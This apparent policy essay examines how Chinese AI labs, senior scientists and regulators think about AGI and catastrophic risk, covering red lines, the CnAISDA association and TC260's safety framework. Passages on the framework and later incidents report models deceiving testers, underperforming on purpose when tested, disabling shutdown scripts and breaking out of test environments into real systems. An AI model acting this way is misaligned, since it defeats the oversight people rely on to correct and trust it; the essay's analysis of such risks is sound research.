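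This could weaken the Western argument that AI could cause a catastrophe at the step Carlsmith called "AI fast". If machines can learn only as fast as factories and hospitals operate, people will have more time to notice a machine with the wrong goals. Wang cites Qian on this point and adds that such machines look like tools, so a government can fit them into its plans more easily than a superintelligence that runs its own research. Qian also read a draft of Wang's essay, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

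Official documents support Qian's account. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) trace government backing for embodied AI (AI that learns through a body, real or simulated) to a Beijing city policy of May 2023. In October 2024 the national standards library published a scale for grading such systems, with AGI as its highest level. In March 2025, Premier Li Qiang included embodied AI in his annual report to the legislature for the first time. One paper they quote, co-written by a researcher at the Beijing Academy of AI, suggests that having a body might be part of the definition of AGI. Several of the scientists they quote work on embodied AI, so it isn't surprising that they consider it essential.

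Other influential people care more about putting AI to use than about AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says that China wants AI to solve practical problems of development, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions. An engineer who agrees with him would probably find a long argument about superintelligence irrelevant.

Qian suspects that the shortage of chips encouraged the interest in robots. China is behind if AGI depends mainly on computing power, but it has an advantage if AGI also depends on factories and on machines working in the real world. She thinks American labs, which have plenty of chips and less manufacturing, have similarly adopted a theory that suits what they have.

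China is pursuing other routes to AGI alongside robots, including large language models and systems modelled on the brain, according to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the study of embodied AI. Qian's survey also finds no consensus among the developers. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in giving its models bodies, and Z.ai treats coding agents as central despite Zhang's talk of hands and feet.

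### Self-improvement under other names

Some Chinese organisations are already doing work that Silicon Valley would call recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the recordings back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. According to Qian, neither organisation used the term recursive self-improvement or its Chinese equivalent. The institute presented its work as progress towards the state's goals for adopting AI.

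These are the organisations' own claims, and a company can have AI write most of its code while people still decide what to write. But the claims do show that a lab can work on the technology that might cause an intelligence explosion without believing in one. Qian doesn't think the labs are hiding anything. Automating programming saves time and money whatever the developers believe about AGI, so a researcher could honestly tell a visitor that recursive self-improvement doesn't interest her while she works on part of it.

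### What the founders say

In July 2026 a transcript of a private talk by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spread on the Chinese internet. He had spoken to investors in May for nearly four hours, including questions. The Chinese business site Huxiu published the text but warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, that software had produced it from a recording, and that it did not distinguish between speakers. Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng say in his closed-door meeting of 3 hours 44 minutes?") that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the content.

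Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase. In 2025 the industry had learned to make models reason step by step, and in 2026 it was building agents. The next step would be continual learning, which would let a model go on learning after training ended. Liang thought such a model could do everything people can do, including develop its own successor. He called this point the "singularity". Embodied AI would come afterwards, with robots that do housework and care for the elderly. He presented the order as a guess and admitted that nobody had yet solved continual learning.

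Liang expects AI to improve itself before it has a body, which is much closer to the Silicon Valley story than to the one Qian describes. He accepts the idea that the Western argument for catastrophe depends on. Yet ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the conversation. At least in his case, a preference for robots can't explain why they didn't.

The restraint Liang called for was in taking profit. He thought AI might eventually make up about 10% of the world economy, and that a company that tried to keep all of it would fail. DeepSeek therefore gives its models away and sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months, although he believed it could charge more. In the Western debate, restraint usually means building powerful systems more slowly, but Liang recommended limiting profit because he thought it would improve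 DeepSeek's chances of building AGI. He was also giving an opinion about who should benefit from AI, one of the questions that Wang assigns to the state.

Other founders have speculated in public. At the January summit, Tang Jie of Z.ai said that computers might surpass people in some areas by combining greater memory, more complex programs and faster search, which could amount to superintelligence. He was "somewhat supportive" of the idea that models could become self-aware, and thought they might one day be conscious. Yan Junjie of MiniMax has said that AGI must work with images and sound as well as text, though his competitors tend to regard MiniMax as a purely commercial company.

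Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, came closest to discussing the danger. According to ChinaTalk's summary of his talk at the summit, he quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's model, to make the point that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. Yang evidently knew that some people wanted to slow down, and he disagreed with them.

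Founders seem to have become more willing to talk about safety later in the year. Xiao wrote in September that Liang and Tang had both recently discussed AGI in public and emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. She doesn't quote them or say where they spoke, and the leaked talk doesn't fit her description of Liang very well. She also thought that people at the leading Chinese labs were becoming more willing to discuss governance. She argues that they should have more regular contact with officials, because companies and universities have much of the knowledge about AI risk and the government has the authority to act on it.

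Founders talk more about AGI than their staff do, as they have investors to persuade and researchers to recruit. A researcher at Moonshot told the visitors, half seriously, that AGI was "the friends you make along the way". Talking about AGI doesn't seem to be taboo. Yicai, a state-owned news outlet, reported on Liang's talk, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Founders are the most visible people in the industry, so a social contract as strict as Wang suggests should restrain them most, yet they speculate freely about machine consciousness and the singularity.

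The founders seem to differ much less from their employees in how they talk about danger. Wang thought the researchers were guarded because foreigners were listening, but Liang was speaking privately to current and potential investors. He spent hours describing a machine that could design its own successor, and apparently nobody asked whether people would be able to control it. His silence about danger doesn't prove that he has no fears, since a founder may be reluctant to share them with investors.

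## How did Chinese scientists come to warn of catastrophe?

Senior Chinese scientists had been asking in print for more than a decade whether people could control such a machine. Most were professors or ran state-backed institutes, and they wrote more for colleagues, officials and the general public than for companies like DeepSeek.

### For and against strong AI

On 7 January 2015 a Chinese newspaper published an article by Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, on whether people could build a "super brain". According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier, because engineers could copy the brain in hardware or software. Such copies would have advantages over human brains, since they could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He hoped such a mind would be less narrow than ours and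 that humanity might merge into it, but he admitted that nobody knew whether the result would be angels or devils.

A month later, a translation of an essay on superintelligence by the American blogger Tim Urban spread widely on WeChat. The essay compared the birth of a superintelligence to the arrival of an all-powerful god, who might or might not be kind. In *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), William Wang (2015) asked whether this was science or junk. Wang was then at Carnegie Mellon University and was writing for the magazine of China's computing society. He complained that the essay alarmed ordinary readers with hand-drawn charts that were not based on real data.

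In January 2018 the same magazine published a much stricter argument by Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University. He argued that mainstream research had never aimed at "strong AI", by which he meant machines with minds and intentions of their own, and would not produce it by accident. Nobody knew how to build such a machine, he wrote, and even if somebody found a way, researchers should not build one, because people could not count on controlling a machine that had its own will and surpassed them in ability.

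Huang, who thought strong AI could be built by copying the brain, replied in the next issue. Most of their colleagues seem to have agreed with him, at least that researchers should try to build it. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), a survey of people in China, most participants wanted strong AI developed, and AI professionals were more confident about this than scholars in the humanities. But most also thought it would take more than ten years, and more of them expected it after 2050 than before, which may have made it easier to support.

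### What could go wrong

By 2020 some Chinese scholars wanted to make the danger a field of study. In *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), Wang Yanyu (2020), who worked at an institute for the history of science in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that existing governance would probably fail to contain strong AI. Wang warned that ethical codes might not bind anyone, companies might not police themselves, and science had no tradition of declaring a subject off limits. One of the paper's keywords was *zhihui zhishi* (致毁知识), knowledge that can bring about ruin.

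A more technical study followed a year later. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) warned that humanity might face major safety risks once AGI arrived. Its seven authors included Huang and his colleague Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the study as part of a project to advise on safe and self-reliant AI.

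They identified three sources of danger: nobody can fully explain what a model has learned, algorithms and hardware can fail, and a system may develop a will of its own that people can't control. They proposed judging how dangerous a system is by its abilities, motives and behaviour. They wanted developers to make models easier to interpret and strictly limit their basic values during research, then choose their motives carefully before deploying them.

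Logogram finds the paper confused in places. It recommends evolutionary algorithms for giving AGI human values, then says in the next paragraph that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult. It also uses "consciousness" to mean both the ability to learn efficiently and the tendency to escape human control.

The confusion about consciousness matters because people who think the danger begins when machines become conscious may conclude that it is very far away. The Western argument for catastrophe requires only a capable system with a slightly wrong goal, whether or not it is conscious.

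Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as intelligent as humans. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that fail unpredictably and that their makers can't explain. He believed better engineering might not solve this completely, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom from human control. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem.

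### Signatures and red lines

Chinese scientists began to sign international warnings in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March, Huang and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The signatories asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May, Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had become a dean at Tsinghua, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

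Zeng took the same message to the UN Security Council that July. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI might cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. His long-term worry was that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and he thought finding one might take decades. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng adds that an AI that keeps evolving could learn to use people's limitations to achieve its own goals.

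In October 2023 a small group of Chinese and Western scientists met near Oxford for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. The main conveners included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* had already come out in Chinese. They called for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled AI development from endangering humanity, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

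The next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of things that no AI system should do. It should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It should also be unable to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might break any of these rules. The scientists needed this last rule because tests are of little use if the system can fool the testers. The list is more practical than a general warning about extinction, since a laboratory can try to measure whether a model copies itself, although someone still has to decide how much help with a weapon is "substantial".

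At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants said some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require developers to prove their systems were safe, and to agree on red lines that other countries could check.

Yao has been among the bluntest Chinese participants. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that people had found a way to make "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing. He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people using them. Comparing AI to a species makes the danger easy to grasp, but it doesn't explain why a machine would want to compete with people. The red lines on power-seeking and deception cover behaviour, so they would be useful even if machines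 had no such wish.

### Access to officials

These scientists had much better access to the government than the young researchers at the labs had. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews, describes academics as the main channels for policy ideas in China. Many advise senior leaders directly. In 2018, for example, Tan explained AI's development and social effects to the committee that runs China's national legislature between sessions (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*).

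Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and in 2024 Xi Jinping praised his work in a public letter. That makes him very hard to dismiss as a crank or as someone under foreign influence. Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, which was among the first in China to build large language models. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy and runs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Zhang Ya-Qin's authority comes from having run a large technology company. His main proposals are practical, such as making every robot or AI agent traceable to a person or company legally responsible for it.

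Xue Lan has perhaps the most direct route. He studies public policy at Tsinghua and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the expert body under the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including one that AI must always remain under human control. In 2024 he led the drafting of a paper that called AI safety a global public good, economists' term for something that benefits every country whether or not it has paid, such as the eradication of a disease. Each country is tempted to leave the work to the others, so governments have a reason to cooperate even if they dislike one another. The argument appeals to self-interest, and an official can accept it without deciding how likely extinction is.

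### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later. He spent more than ten years at IBM in the United States and then led AI work at the online retailer JD.com. He says he has thought about AGI since 2016, but he began speaking publicly about safety only in the past few years.

His best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law". The name refers to a graph with a model's capability along the bottom and its safety up the side, where the line rises at 45 degrees if both improve at the same rate. Zhou thinks AI has fallen below this line because developers have improved capability much faster than safety. He accepts short-term departures, but thinks AI should not stay below the line for long, or above it, because too much emphasis on safety would hold back development and industry.

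The law is hard to apply because the two axes have no common unit. Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of programming problems, up from its predecessor's 40%, and refuses 95% of dangerous requests, up from 90%. Its capability score has risen by half and its safety score by about a twentieth, which puts it far below the line. But the share of dangerous requests it answers has also halved, and on that measure it might be above the line. Even the equal progress the law requires may not be enough, because a model twice as good at designing viruses may need safeguards much more than twice as good.

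The law works better as an argument about budgets, since few people would claim that labs spend as much on safety as on capability. Zhou followed it with a "causal ladder" that sorts safety methods into three levels. Methods on the lowest level train a model to behave roughly as intended, those on the middle level let people inspect and correct it, and those on the highest have it reflect on its own values. Logogram doubts some of the sorting and sees the ladder more as a list of research areas than as a plan for safe AGI, but credits Zhou's laboratory with some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

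Huang has reached a similar position. In 2025 he still defended the six-month pause, but he also said that people shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp when they could build a stronger shield.

### Building a safety institute

Britain invited China to its November 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, despite criticism at home, and China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. China had no such institute and was not in the network that these two and several later institutes formed, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute* (2025).

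At the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for one the following month, as ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute* reports. Later in July, a major Party meeting set the goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety.

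Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Months passed without an official announcement.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the event with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, which Yao leads. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now runs a security centre at Tsinghua, presented the association as China's equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes and said it had government support. The association brought together existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry,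 so the government did not have to choose between competitors.

The association's main job is to represent China abroad. In Paris it called for scientific agreement on red lines, and for early warnings about systems that could threaten human existence. It also advises the government. Some of its members test models, but the association itself doesn't. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own budget or staff, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. The association's address and phone number were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name puts "development" first.

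Still, the association gave its founders a public platform. In July 2025 it hosted the first main session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. That October, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety* said the group still faced obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a planned international organisation backed by Beijing would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad.

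Its founders had other ways of reaching foreigners. Fu's centre at Tsinghua, CISS, has argued that AI safety should be an important topic in any high-level contact between China and the United States, because no country can manage the worst risks alone. Her deputy, Xiao Qian, made a similar case in September 2026.

### Is it only diplomacy?

A sceptic would say that Chinese scientists gave up very little by making these warnings. In March 2023 no Chinese lab had a model as good as GPT-4, so a pause on anything more powerful would have stopped OpenAI and given everyone else time to catch up. A professor who signs a statement with Bengio gains an international reputation for foresight, and the government gets respected people to speak for China at summits. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

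This view has some merit, and Logogram finds it plausible that some experts speak about safety largely to improve their own standing. But the warnings are unlikely to have been staged for foreigners. Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo mostly spoke in Chinese, often to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted their remarks in English. Many of the warnings also came before the government had much use for them. When Zhou Zhihua told colleagues not to build strong AI in 2018, there was no AI safety summit for a Chinese delegate to attend, and the government was planning for China to lead the world in AI.

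Safety research takes staff and computing power that institutes could use for something else, so the amount they do is a better test of their commitment than their sincerity. The results are mixed. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with the risks as in development, but the Beijing Academy has not been a major producer of safety research. Shanghai AI Laboratory has put far more into it. Slides from Concordia AI also show that Chinese researchers, who previously concentrated on offensive or forbidden content, now focus more on whether models seek power or could help make chemical and biological weapons.

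### How much came through the movement?

None of these scientists is known to be an effective altruist, but the movement's writing had clearly reached some of them. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues cites *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *Life 3.0* by Tegmark. It also cites a 2016 paper on AI safety problems whose first author was Dario Amodei. Liu and colleagues' advice to choose a machine's motives closely follows a section of Bostrom's book on what he calls "motivation selection".

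The movement also had ties to most of the organisations that brought Chinese and Western scientists together. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. It also funded FAR.AI, a non-profit that helped organise the first International Dialogue. In June 2023 Russell and Yao discussed AI on stage at the Beijing Academy's conference, where Concordia AI helped run the safety sessions. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng later helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Bengio. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin advised on the report.

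The influence was much stronger on some people than on others. Huang's first article appeared a month before Urban's essay came out in Chinese, and his argument grew out of his own work on imitating the brain. Zhang Bo's worries came from decades of building systems that broke in unexpected ways. Zhou Zhihua's case against strong AI is stricter than the position of most effective altruists, many of whom would welcome a safe AGI. Contact with Western colleagues probably mattered more for Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, because their best-known warnings date from 2023 and later. Nobody has shown whether the meetings changed their minds or only gave them an occasion to speak.

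Chinese participants also sometimes disagreed with what they heard. In Paris, Fu Ying publicly disputed the view of Bengio, who fears that anyone could misuse powerful models once their developers release them openly. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness also helps people find problems. Many of the leading open developers are Chinese, so this position was also convenient for a Chinese diplomat.

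The movement did contribute to China's warnings, since its donors paid for some of the meetings and its authors supplied some of the arguments. But it could not have given anyone a letter from Xi Jinping or a seat on a national committee. MIRI, which published its collection of Chinese warnings in April 2026, is part of the movement and has an interest in finding allies in Beijing. Most of the people it would want as allies had become influential long before they met any effective altruists or rationalists from Oxford or Berkeley.

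The warnings could also easily have reached the companies through Yao's former students. Graduates of his undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, known as the Yao Class, have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Yet the visitors heard little at the labs in 2026 about the dangers that Yao and his colleagues had described in public.

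## How does the Chinese state define AI danger?

Engineers at these companies can ignore a professor's warnings, but they need regulators to approve their products. Officials define danger much more broadly than Yao does. Their definition includes forbidden political content, leaked personal data, foreign hackers, American export controls and, increasingly, AI systems that people can't stop. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers protection against all of these.

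### Safety and security in one word

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, which in English usually means protection from accidents, and security, which usually means protection from enemies. A bridge can lack *anquan* because its bolts are rusty or because saboteurs can easily reach it, and the listener works out from the context which is meant.

In AI policy, the context often doesn't show whether *anquan* means safety or security, and a Chinese official can mean both at once. Officials constantly repeat that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. If the word means safety, a company should fix a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice before selling it. If it means security, the company should stop the chatbot from attacking the Party and keep foreign spies away from the model.

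Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun puts equal emphasis on AI development and "security", then promises that AI will be "safe, reliable and controllable". The standard Chinese slogans use *anquan* in both places. Concordia has avoided the choice in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, by printing "safe/secure".

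TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes China's main guidance on AI risk and uses *anquan* to mean both security and safety. On the cover of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the word is translated as "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name and "Safety" in the title. It then appears five times in the first sentence of the framework's principles. The first use is part of a phrase that Chinese diplomats apply to relations between states, so it must mean security. The last describes AI that should also be reliable, fair and transparent, so an engineer would read it as safety.

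The ambiguity makes it easy for officials to take up AI safety, because they already have ministries, budgets and laws for *anquan*. But a foreign researcher who hears an official promise *anquan* may not know whether the official means alignment or censorship.

### The holistic national security concept

In April 2014 Xi Jinping introduced the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), which treats political, military, economic, cultural, technological and other kinds of security as one field under Party leadership. A flood, a bank failure, a stolen chip design and a street protest can all count as national security problems under this concept. Xi called the people's security its purpose and political security, which means above all keeping the Party in power, its foundation.

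Officials have since added AI to the field of national security. The Party meeting of July 2024 set the goal of a system for supervising AI safety, and its decision lists that goal in the national security section, alongside biosecurity and cybersecurity. AI safety came up repeatedly in national security planning in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) and the issue that followed. The later issue summarises an essay whose writer thought AI might reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and how societies govern themselves.

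This doctrine easily covers an AI system that escapes human control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that such a system would also have escaped the Party's control. A government that tries to supervise every important source of power in the country doesn't need a theory about the long-run future to see the danger in one it can't switch off.

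### Three versions of the framework

TC260 has published its framework every September since 2024, during national cybersecurity week. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI, guides the work. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that TC260 brought together research institutes, companies and two bodies close to the CAC for version 3.0. Alibaba and Huawei had helped with version 2.0. Alibaba owns Qwen, one of the six developers, and has therefore taken part in defining the risks.

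All three versions sort risks by source. Inherent risks come from the technology, such as a model that invents facts or was trained on poisoned data. Application risks come from how people use it. The drafters also list derivative risks, which affect society, the environment and ethics, and include the possible loss of human control.

In 2024 the framework's drafters treated loss of control as a distant possibility. They could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to the start of this scenario, according to the Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That version also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Sheehan and Singer note that the drafters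 recommended "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages.

Version 3.0 lists some of this behaviour among the ordinary faults of current models, alongside invented facts. It says that models may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers and hide their real abilities. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working, or did worse on purpose once they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It doesn't name any companies, but OpenAI's agents had done much the same to the model repository Hugging Face two months earlier.

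The drafters also warn that an agent may form an intention to attack a computer network while pursuing a legitimate task. This is very close to the Western worry about capable systems and, unlike the 2024 scenario, doesn't depend on machine consciousness. In the preface, they say that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction go beyond human foresight and control. They want shared international guidelines for "catastrophic risks". These two pages show that Chinese officials have heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

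The framework also uses "loss of control" to describe the spread of weapons knowledge. Version 1.0 already mentioned that AI might help someone obtain nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge, as Geopolitechs notes. Version 2.0 has a fuller warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern here is that a terrorist could get this knowledge, even from a model that obeys its user. The proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. An official who speaks of loss of control may therefore mean either a rogue model or the misuse of an obedient one.

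Version 3.0 has a new section on cyberattacks, which says that attackers can now give orders in ordinary language and that defences relying on fixed rules may fail against AI that changes its approach. It adds that countries are developing AI at different speeds, which could upset the balance of power in cyberspace. That month, according to Reuters, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to the computer systems that China's essential services depend on.

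The committee has been slower to criticise open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which Chinese companies lead the world in releasing. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. Version 2.0 warns that flaws in one model could spread to others built on it and that criminals could train malicious versions, but its only technical remedy is for developers to assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly. Version 3.0 admits that users can strip the safeguards out of an open model and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't audit their rules. Both criticisms are fair, and presenting them together also suits China's industry.

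In 2024, TC260 referred to jobs only vaguely, saying that AI might disturb the social order by changing traditional views of employment, fertility and education. A year later, it stated plainly that labour was losing value as a factor of production and that demand for traditional labour would fall sharply. The movement considers mass unemployment a serious problem but not an existential risk. TC260 groups it with loss of control because both are effects of AI on society.

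Some other entries would look strange in a Western document on AI safety. TC260's inherent risks include countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, as the United States does. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling AI risk warning: what should we do?") also lists threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the gap between those who have AI and those who don't. The appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

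### Does any of it bind?

The framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told the state broadcaster in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance gets another upgrade") that regulators can use it like a ruler to measure a company. A company that ignores the framework breaks no rule, but regulators may still assess the company against it.

Parts of the framework can also become binding rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards that would put it into practice, and standards for labelling AI-generated content soon took effect. Sheehan and Singer think China will turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary framework. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on"), an official researcher describes a system for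 version 3.0 in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. But an official at one of the CAC's centres told CNR that routine professional testing of models' guardrails, and for back doors in open-source components, still lagged behind.

The rules companies must already obey mostly concern content. Since August 2023, anyone offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep the service from producing material that could undermine state power or national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment before the government can add it to its list of approved products.

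TC260's 2024 standard for these assessments requires a company to test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail. Such a test can show whether a model gives the approved answer about the Party's history, but not whether an agent would disable its own shutdown script during a long task, because finding that out requires watching what the agent does.

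Regulators have real power over launches. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect. No Western government has delayed the industry in quite this way over what a chatbot might say. The delay shows that Chinese officials could hold back a model they considered uncontrollable, if they had a way to test for this and wanted to use it.

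Chinese officials have moved more slowly on a general AI law than on narrower social problems. Legislative plans in 2025 suggested no hurry to pass a general law, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, and the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms rather than emerging dangers from the most advanced models. When legislators added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, the newsletter found that the new clause created no duties for developers. Its issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes binding rules on companion chatbots, as well as a 90-page TC260 report on agents that is only research.

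### What officials worry about in practice

The best outside account of official priorities is *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It found that regulators were still concerned mainly with information security and politically sensitive content. Contacts close to the regulators said that safety in practice meant "security and information control". Officials paid comparatively little attention to chemical or biological misuse, and proposals about loss of control seemed unlikely to gain their support.

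Less than two months later, the same regulators spoke quite differently about AI risks. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. Version 3.0 came out four days later.

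Two incidents explain some of the change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese officials could no longer treat such behaviour as hypothetical or purely American.

The two accounts also differ in subject, since Graylin and colleagues were reporting what regulators spend their time on, and Wang was saying what regulators should look out for. In August 2024 the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, gave leaked personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations as his examples of misuse, *AI Safety in China* reported. The list has grown since, but the enforceable rules still cover the older problems, and most of the staff probably still work on them.

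Wang's version of loss of control also falls within the CAC's existing job. To a cybersecurity regulator, an agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks a hospital's computers is a new kind of hacker. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour. An official can enforce this without having an opinion on whether a superintelligence would try to exterminate people. TC260's report on agents likewise concentrates on data leaks, misused tools and failures that spread between systems.

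China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse says would be the first in the world. The final version will show how far official attention has moved. If it requires developers to test for deception or self-copying, regulators will have turned some of the language of September 2026 into law. The description from Shanghai will still be roughly right if the standard covers only passwords, permissions and activity logs.

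A major state-affiliated think tank has defended current priorities. According to *AI Safety in China*, the think tank accepted that AGI could lead to a loss of control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. It also tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, a problem companies could start to fix immediately.

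An effective altruist would object that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone in China means 1.4 million expected deaths. The think tank could reasonably reply that a regulator with limited staff should start with harms it can observe. Effective altruists also disagree about how much weight to give such small probabilities, but in Beijing the people who set priorities are sceptical of them.

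### Signals from the top

China's leaders have talked about AI risk more often since 2025. That January, Ding Xuexiang, one of the country's seven most senior officials, warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI. In April, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 repeated this list almost word for word in version 3.0, under the principle of preventing loss of control. A few words from Xi can therefore give a committee permission to go further and the language to do so.

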